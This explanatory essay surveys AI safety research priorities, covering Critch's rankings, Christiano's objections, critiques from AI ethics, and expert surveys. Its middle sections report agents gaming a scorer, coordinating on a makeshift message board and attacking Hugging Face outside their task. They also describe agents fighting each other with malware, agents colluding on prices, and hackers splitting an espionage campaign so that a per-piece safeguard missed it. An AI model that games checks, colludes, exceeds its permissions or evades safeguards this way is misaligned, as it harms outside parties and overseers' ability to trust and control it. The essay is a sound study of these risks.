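| Preference learning | One / one | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | One / one | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
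| Human-robot interaction | One / one | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability | One / one | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness | Many / one | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice | Many / one | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability | Many / many | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is reliability in conditions that differ from training. Preference learning includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies now use routinely, much as Critch forecast. Accountability research is meant to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do. Fairness and accountability have their own research communities, and some of their members object to organising the field around catastrophe.

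The scores depend more on how Critch expects people to use the research than on the number of people and systems involved. Interpretability scores 8 although it concerns one person and one system, because he thinks institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to each other. Rival companies or countries would cooperate more easily if each could check what the other's systems were doing. Preference learning scores 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertising. Agent foundations scores 3 as a compromise, because he thinks some uses could be extremely helpful and others harmful.

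### A million operations

Critch uses some arithmetic to explain why very rare failures matter. Imagine an operation that happens a million times, such as a person handing a decision to an AI system, or one AI system building another. If each operation is safe with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. For that chance to be 55%:

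- p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

Each operation therefore has to be about 99.99994% safe, which allows one failure in roughly 1.7 million.

The calculation assumes that operations fail independently. Suppose instead that all million operations use the same model, which has a 45% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail. Each operation is then only 55% safe, but the chance that all of them are safe is also 55%. So if failures tend to occur together, individual operations don't need to be as safe as Critch's figure suggests. But a flawed model would fail everywhere at once, which would be much harder to recover from than scattered failures.

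Current agents tend to fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all kept sending requests to run their own jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

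For harm that adds up, such as pollution, independence doesn't matter. To keep the expected total below 100 units over a million operations, the average has to stay below 0.0001 units however the failures are related. (Critch gives 0.00001, apparently a slip.)

### Christiano's objections

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who worked with Leike and others on the backflip method, questioned the low scores for alignment and robustness. Critch had seen alignment as useful mainly as a metaphor for governing AI worldwide or as a way to build AI powerful enough to make the world safe, and he thought the second came close to trying to take over the world. Christiano replied that alignment had a much simpler use. Very capable systems may try to do things that nobody wants, and developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do. He also opposed taking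 over the world, but noted that aligned AI could help people negotiate agreements.

They also disagreed about what happens when research makes AI more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product once its reliability and speed scores total 100. If research raises the reliability score from 50 to 60, the company can release the product with a speed score of 40 instead of 50, so the product comes out sooner but is also safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he treats it as the only factor. In his view, the company waits until reliability reaches a fixed score, so the research changes when the product comes out but not how good it is.

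Christiano's broadest question was what technical problem would remain once each system was aligned. Companies and governments could use aligned AI as individuals do, and systems representing different people could take part in markets and democracies. If those institutions weren't good enough, he favoured improving them directly, and he didn't think this was mainly a job for computer scientists.

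Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't make society healthier, and may only speed up a destructive outcome. He wanted systems designed from the start to fit into society, so that outsiders could see what the systems were doing and that it was fair. Otherwise, he thought, people would fight over the systems. He said problems other than misaligned individual systems accounted for the largest share of the existential risk he saw.

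This describes the kind of problem he had in mind, but not a research result that would solve it. Two other comments strengthen Christiano's position. Nisan argued that work on AI that serves many people may depend on work on AI that serves one. For example, an AI system that helps two people write a contract, within limits set by a third, must first be able to do what one person wants. Rohin Shah agreed that companies have strong incentives to align their systems, but had still put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future.

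Critch was right that companies would put a lot of work into alignment. But further research isn't redundant, because frontier models in 2026 still sometimes sabotage code and attack systems they have no permission to access.

### Prices, turf wars and votes

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several systems train in a shared environment, so the best action for each depends on what the others do. Cooperative AI is the broader study of how to get good results from such groups.

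Suppose two shops each pay 10 for an item, and 100 customers will buy from whichever is cheaper, at any price up to 20. If both charge 20, each sells 50 items and makes a profit of 500. If one cuts its price to 19, it sells all 100 and makes 900, and the other makes nothing. Each shop has a reason to undercut the other until the price is barely above 10, which is good for customers. If the shops agree to stay at 20, they make more profit at the customers' expense.

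Anthropic ran a game like this with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each agent served its owner well, and the agents cooperated with one another, but any customers would have overpaid.

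Cooperation between agents is not always good for people, which is partly why Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and worried that machines that cooperate better than people do might gradually displace them. He was most interested in research where agents train separately, have different goals and can communicate, because systems from rival institutions will probably interact this way.

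Agents can also come into conflict with each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and fought back with increasingly aggressive malware. In 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This gives some support to Christiano's view that better individual models would solve part of the group problem. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and force can do damage that a later apology doesn't repair.

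These experiments involve only a few agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies larger groups by having language models write their strategies as programs. Researchers can inspect the programs before anyone uses them, then run hundreds together.

Computational social choice uses algorithms to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose a town has to choose policy A, B or C for a shared AI system. A third of residents rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so most residents would prefer a different policy whichever one the town picks. If residents vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C and then put the winner against A, A wins. Whoever sets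 the order can therefore decide the result. Even an AI system that understood each resident perfectly could not determine which order is fair.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents formed a large group without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and intended each agent to work alone. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw, but the exercises' creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible.

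According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in a software store they all used. One of them turned part of the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them, so they set up joint projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

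The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents sought private data there that might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one of them found a way to access files, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part. METR looked at 533 agents already established on the board and found that over 90% quickly joined, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

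This is strong evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss dangerous behaviour. METR thinks that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. An agent working by itself would also have no reason to sacrifice its own task. The near-unanimous response fits the pattern of correlated failure, though the agents also influenced each other directly. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were.

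In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) concludes that a group of agents need not have the safety properties of its members. His clearest example comes from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then passed the pieces to separate Claude agents. A safeguard that judged each piece on its own had little basis for flagging any of them.

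But the Hugging Face attack doesn't show that a group can corrupt well-behaved agents. As Anderson notes, the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The attack also doesn't show what happens between rival institutions, since one company ran all the agents. A model that reliably refused to attack outsiders would have prevented the whole incident, and building one is ordinary alignment work. The incident therefore supports Christiano's priorities about as much as it supports Critch's.

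The agents usually targeted the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

It is unclear how much the group itself contributed, because nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents played an important part. If so, different training might remove much of the problem. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

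Agents working together aren't always more capable than agents working separately. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws as a group, and they found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 while processing 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were in parts of the code where the separate agents had no instructions to look. Without those, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

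### Skills for work on groups

Researchers who study groups of agents need some game theory to recognise when sensible individual choices will produce a bad result for everyone. They also need to know how to run many agents at once and judge how much evidence the results provide. For example, 1,200 agents reading the same message board are closer to one observation than to 1,200, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others'.

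The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson works, wants tests for dangerous abilities or goals that a group of AI agents has but its individual members lack, such as coordinating to resist shutdown or communicating in secret. Anderson found almost no tests of groups in the documents that companies publish about their models, so someone who can design good ones has plenty of room to contribute. Small experiments like the pricing game need only a few agents and simple rules, so they are a practical place for a newcomer to start.

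Investigating a real incident requires the company's cooperation and a lot of computing. METR and Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data. Investigators therefore need to be good at checking an AI system's analysis against the original records.

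Work on social choice and accountability requires the mathematics of voting and incentives, plus a good understanding of law and regulation. Holtman advised researchers to read about how other high-risk industries have managed their safety problems, or failed to. Critch recommended human-robot interaction as training, because it forces researchers to think about real people and what they want.

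## The case against organising the field around catastrophe

Critch gave fairness and accountability research fairly high scores, but only for how much it might help prevent an existential catastrophe. Many people in those fields, who usually call their subject AI ethics, object to that measure. They study harms that AI systems already cause. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites several examples, including face-analysis software with higher error rates for some groups, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients, and language models with hidden biases against a dialect. Critics say that ranking problems by their potential for catastrophe draws talent away from work on harms like these and lets a small, connected community decide whose harm counts.

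An example shows why they worry about who decides. Suppose one project would stop a hospital algorithm from wrongly denying care to 50,000 people, and another would cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction project saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If it cuts the chance by only one in 100 million, it saves 80. Nobody can measure the change in extinction risk the way an auditor can count patients, so whoever supplies that number determines which project ranks higher.

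### Who chooses the problems

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, from the study of existential risk, and from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They examine four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

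They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted to the same forums. Each step is reasonable, but the student hears much the same ideas at each stage.

In a community like this, people can mistake agreement for independent confirmation. A forecaster reads the forums, a career adviser quotes the forecaster, and a funder notices that all the best applicants think the problem is urgent. Todd gathered his dates for automated AI research largely in conversation, so they have this weakness.

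Funding is concentrated too. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues say the community remains strong. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in areas it had listed after consulting its own technical advisers. It encouraged people who had barely thought about these areas to apply, but a single funder had drawn up the list.

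Building separate institutions for AI safety made sense in 2015 because academics did not yet respect the subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worked outside academia avoided its drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

This suggests which of the community's claims about AI outsiders should discount, though it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Even a critic of effective altruism could have counted the agents that attacked Hugging Face, given the right logs. By contrast, a 10% estimate of existential risk is a personal judgement. Similar estimates from many people who share friends, funders and reading lists are much weaker evidence than they would be from the same number of strangers.

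### Where the ideas came from

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) makes a more hostile argument about the field's origins. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping movements, several of which look forward to technology transforming humanity. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race to build general AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that movement survive among the people building general AI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where, according to Time, she and her colleagues also study the tech industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

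This is mostly an objection to people and traditions, so it can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a leading eugenicist, but correlations are still useful. The argument also doesn't show what any particular researcher believes. As Globaia notes in a digest of the paper, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views.

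Gebru and Torres's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the history. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety protocols for such systems, instead of a system meant to do everything. This advice is aimed at people deciding what to build, and it helps less with making existing general-purpose models safer.

The history does provide a reason to check whether the field has the blind spots that its critics would predict.

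### What conference papers study

Silva and Oduro made that check. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the well-off white man as if he represented all humanity. They predicted that safety research would leave out harm to Black people, and stated which results would count against that prediction.

They collected titles and abstracts from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted all 69,290 papers into ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They didn't rely on keywords because "alignment", for example, can also mean lining up two images. They instructed the model to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, and it put 8,374 papers in those two classes. A related model then reread these with more detailed instructions, removed papers where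 ethics or safety was a side note, and recorded the methods and harms each abstract mentioned. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those the conferences accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety overtook ethics in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers.

| Share of papers that: | Safety | Ethics |
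|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Include human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Several papers in the ethics class found that standard safety measures, such as toxic-language filters and alignment training, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. This is the critics' best evidence, because the people trying to make models safer are causing the harm, and papers labelled "safety" rarely mention it.

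Company policies have a similar gap. Most frontier developers' safety frameworks specify what the company must do if a model becomes dangerous in areas such as biological weapons or hacking, but not what it must do if a model discriminates on a large scale. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

### How the definitions shape the counts

The difference between 11% and 78% is largely due to the instructions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most papers in that class were bound to mention such harms. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing an AI-assisted pandemic could count as mentioning no such harm. The 11% is a reasonable measure of how often safety researchers name social harms, but a poor measure of how much they care about people.

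The instructions also placed most research on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, depends on which papers the model labelled as safety. The other two are more convincing. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

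Even the growth figures depend partly on definitions. Robustness research counted as reliability if it concerned a narrow image classifier, but as safety if it concerned a language model. Many researchers switched from image classifiers to language models during these years, so some of the growth may be similar work counted under a different category.

The labels seem fairly dependable. A model from a different company gave the same answer as the original on whether to keep or drop a paper in 98% of cases, and on whether an abstract mentioned social harm in 85%. One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 73% of them. But nobody checked the cases where both models agreed, and two language models can make the same mistake.

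The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. Silva and Oduro were surprised to find only 28 safety papers on controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, 11 of them on tests for dangerous capabilities. The annual catalogue of technical safety research lists about three times as many papers on capability evaluations for 2025 alone, although it uses different categories.

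### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), studied which researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, and they defined safety much more broadly than Silva and Oduro did. Silva and Oduro's study included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, but its model put only 27% of them in its safety class.

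Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. The separation is considerable, since random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about 50%. But 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with a calculation that assigns every author to only one field, so the 83.1% figure probably understates how many people work on both.

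Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect safety and ethics research is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors.

The two groups may disagree less about danger than their rhetoric suggests. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the seriousness of four risks similarly, including loss of skills, biased decisions and human extinction. They rated both biased decisions and extinction as high risks. However, the study recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so it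 probably missed the people who most dislike the other side.

### Whether scale settles the question

People usually defend the field's priorities by pointing to the scale of the possible harm. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that other problems stop mattering once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the prospect of machines replacing people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

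People who prioritise catastrophe are right that extinction would be worse than discrimination, including for everyone who now suffers discrimination. But effective altruists also consider tractability and neglectedness, and a documented harm may be easier to reduce. Neglectedness also favours safety over discrimination research less than it used to, since the two fields published similar numbers of conference papers in 2025. However, some safety topics still have very few papers, so that comparison is too broad to guide career choices.

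There is less evidence that safety has drained talent from ethics. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Ethics might have grown faster if safety hadn't competed for students and money, but Silva and Oduro's figures can't show whether it would have.

Another reply, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. This argument has some merit, but safety researchers have the same trouble with "human values".

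Some people who work on safety would accept much of the criticism. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the "Safety Conception", under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. This would include most fairness research. They find this account appealing, but say it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk.

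The two fields can also use each other's methods. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools in audits for bias, and asking people affected by a system which values it should follow. They also propose tests that require a model to both resist manipulation and treat groups fairly. Suppose a safety filter blocks 1% of innocent requests. It could be blocking 5.5% of such requests from a tenth of its users and 0.5% from everyone else. Researchers studying the filter, or a company deciding whether to release it, would miss this if they looked only at the average.

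### Skills for studying people

Critics say the field is especially short of people who can study how AI affects its users. Researchers in explainable AI once assumed that people would make better decisions if a system explained its answers. Others tested this and found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much. The trial of AI help for novice biologists also contradicted expert predictions.

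In the survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers of every kind wanted to do more work with human participants. Technical researchers valued this work less than sociotechnical researchers and were less sure how to do it. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

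The work requires people who can design surveys and experiments, conduct interviews, recruit suitable participants and get ethical approval. They also need to judge whether a measurement captures the intended harm. One technical researcher complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as the measure of goodness. Another interviewee argued that ten careful interviews can teach a lot, which is easy to forget for researchers used to millions of data points. Auditors of a deployed system also need to know the institution that uses it, such as a hospital or a court.

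Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", or adding a few participants to make a weak study look rigorous. Someone trained in psychology or sociology could help prevent this, using skills that few machine learning researchers have. They may need a university partner, because companies and nonprofits often have no formal ethics review. One policy manager at a nonprofit solves this by funding university students to run the studies.

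## Which problems come out on top, and how good the evidence is

Each view so far puts a different problem first, and little evidence compares them. Most published lists of research priorities don't rank their items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects the points of broad agreement that remained after drafts were circulated to conference participants over several rounds. This method suits a shared agenda, but it leaves out the disagreements that someone choosing a subfield most needs to know about.

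The main attempt at a ranking comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. (Joe O'Brien led it. He is not the O'Brien whose team filtered biology out of training data.)

### What the experts put first

They divided technical safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did, between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, respondents said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements:

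- importance: solving the area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage
- tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress

Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25. These areas came top:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
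|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

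All five are about predicting, measuring or watching what models do. Theories of why deep learning works came last.

O'Brien and colleagues also picked out eight areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
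| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Security of weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Six of these are security problems. Someone choosing a career should take this list as seriously as the top five, because a low score here may only mean that the work is expensive or slow. That is a good reason for a funder with $10 million and two years to avoid it, but it may not be for someone who can work on it for 20 years.

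### How fragile the order is

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the average would have been 4.33 and the score about 18.4 (4.33 × 4.25), which would have put the area sixth. The same change to one of the nine importance ratings for monitoring agents would have moved that area from fourth to fifth. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

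More raters would help, but they wouldn't correct for differences between the groups rating each field. Respondents chose which fields to rate, so the people who scored nuclear and biological evaluations were mostly not the people who scored debate. If experts in one field are more generous, or fonder of their own subject, all of that field's scores rise. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check for this.

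Average ratings also hide disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues combined the spread of ratings for importance and tractability, and found the widest disagreement over "verifiable and robust AI architectures", which covers much of the work on formal guarantees. Its average importance rating from twelve people was 3.92, which on its own looks like mild approval. Raters also disagreed strongly about features and circuits in interpretability. Someone deciding whether to join one of these fields learns little from the average and would do better to find out what the two sides disagree about.

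According to the write-up, the 15 most promising areas all averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of them scored below 4 for tractability. The write-up also recommends that funders support "scalable oversight tools", although debate, the highest-ranked of the five areas under scalable oversight, came 32nd. The recommendation makes more sense if it refers to monitoring agents, which came fourth.

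Twenty-nine areas received too few ratings to rank. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so the ranking doesn't show how the problems raised by critics of the field compare with others. They also include evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research, which is much more pressing now than it was in early 2025. To their credit, respondents put every multi-agent area in the top 30 more than a year before hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together.

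Readers worried about extinction have a further reason for caution, because an accident that killed 101 people would count as severe harm in this survey. An area could therefore score 5 for importance without doing anything about the worst outcomes.

### How neglected each area is

The survey's score has no separate factor for neglectedness, and adding one would be a mistake. In the three-factor formula, tractability measures progress per percentage increase in resources. The survey instead asked about progress from a fixed $10 million, which is a much larger percentage increase for a tiny field than for a large one. Respondents who answered the question as written therefore already accounted for neglectedness. But few of them can have known how much each field was spending, so counting the people and papers in each field is still worthwhile.

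The most detailed public head count, from September 2025, found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The technical list has 70 entries, including the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. It lists Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

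One academic objected that this is a count of people at AI safety organisations. It leaves out university researchers who do safety work without using the label, and it includes staff at safety organisations who do other things. The academic expected the count to be too low overall, and the compiler largely agreed. But it may be too high for a Cambridge centre credited with 25 people, where one researcher thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

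The non-technical figure rose from about 100 people in 2022 to 489 in 2025, an apparent fivefold increase. However, organisations founded by 2022 account for about 290 of the 489. Some of these organisations have surely grown, but part of the increase probably comes from a longer list.

The 2026 count covers only four companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, used data from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 2025 count had only 85 technical staff across the first three companies. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai also used a much broader definition that included temporary fellows and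 people paid for reporting bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the Glass.ai figures were too low but declined to provide their own.

The annual shallow review of technical safety research, using an even broader count, estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on the routine training of models to behave better. That is nearly as many as the head count found in the whole technical field. Whether there are 600 or 2,000 safety researchers therefore depends mostly on whether you count people whose main job is to improve a product. The difference between those figures is about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a factor of ten.

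### What the field publishes

The review also lists papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025 by research agenda. Adding up its entries, and sorting the organisations in the head count by their stated speciality, gives a rough picture of where the effort goes:

| Area | Entries in the review | People at specialist organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 183 | 100 |
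| Theory | 65 | 12 |
| Many agents or many people | 62 | 11 |

Another 222 entries are about controlling or improving the behaviour of current models. Debate has 6 and weak-to-strong training has 4, which is surprisingly few for methods that get so much discussion.

These numbers are good enough to show that interpretability is far bigger than agent foundations, but too rough to rank areas of similar size. The same work can appear under several headings. The 122 people counted in interpretability include all 40 counted at Anthropic, many of whom surely work on other things.

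The review's *Methodology* also lists the topics it excludes, including misuse, policy, standards and secure data centres, so a low count for security would mean nothing. The review has about 800 links, up from 300 the year before, but its compilers think the field grows by only about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase comes from a more thorough search, as they partly acknowledge.

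The review also contains errors. A member of AE Studio, a company whose work it covers, reported that three entries had correct links but invented titles, and that a listed critique of the company's approach did not exist and had an obvious placeholder as its web address. The compilers say they wrote the review themselves and used language models only for simple, supervised tasks. Three wrong titles barely affect a tally, but nobody has reported checking the rest.

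### Critch's forecasts so far

Critch published his scores in November 2020, and his forecasts for 2030 still have four years to run. Counting people and papers can test only part of his predictions, because he was scoring technical progress rather than popularity.

He expected neglect of interpretability to fall from 6 to 2. That already looks right as a prediction about attention, but it looks optimistic about progress, since Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse engineering as its main aim and the experts in the 2025 survey still gave the study of how models reason the highest possible score for importance. He also expected neglect of preference learning to fall from 1 to 0, which has held up well as a prediction about effort.

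His worst forecast so far is for multi-agent reinforcement learning, at least for the part that matters to safety. He predicted a fall from 4 to 0. Companies do now run large groups of agents, but Anderson found almost no tests of groups in their published documents, and the head count includes only two organisations that specialise in aligning many agents. Commercial demand has done much more to develop the ability to run such groups than ways to check them.

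Critch expected agent foundations to stay neglected, with its neglect score falling from 8 to 7. That now looks slightly too hopeful. In 2020, he thought MIRI produced about half the world's progress in the area. The 2025 head count records that MIRI's ten technical researchers stopped in 2024, and it lists MIRI under advocacy. That left eight people working on agent foundations at three organisations. AI-written proofs may make up for some of this loss.

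The remaining forecasts are hard to test. Ethics papers at major conferences nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, which is consistent with fairness becoming slightly less neglected. There is no good count of papers on accountability, which Critch rated highest along with interpretability.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose someone is choosing between designing tests for hidden misalignment and protecting model weights from theft. Assume that AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, all of it from either misalignment or misuse. Assume also that solving the testing problem would remove a quarter of the misalignment risk, and solving weight security would remove a quarter of the misuse risk.

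Suppose 100 people work on the tests, and doubling that number would solve 10% of the problem. One more person would add 1% to the workforce and solve 0.1% of the problem. Suppose also that weight security has 20 people and is harder, so doubling its workforce would solve only 2% of the problem. One more person would add 5% to that workforce and also solve 0.1%. The two workforce figures are close to the totals in the head count for evaluation and AI security organisations. The other figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

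If misalignment accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk, one more person on testing reduces the total risk by:

- 25% × 8% × 0.1% = 0.002%, or 20 in a million

The other combinations work the same way:

| Reduction in risk per extra person (in a million) | Testing | Weight security, if 20 people do it | Weight security, if 100 people do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment 8 points, misuse 2 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
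| Misalignment 3 points, misuse 7 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

With 20 people in security, the ranking flips when the assumption about risk changes. The last column repeats the calculation on the assumption that the head count missed another 80 people working on security at AI companies, which is quite possible. Testing then ranks first under either assumption about risk. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about risk that nobody can measure, and on how many people work in security, which has not been properly counted. The calculation also leaves out how security helps contain misaligned models.

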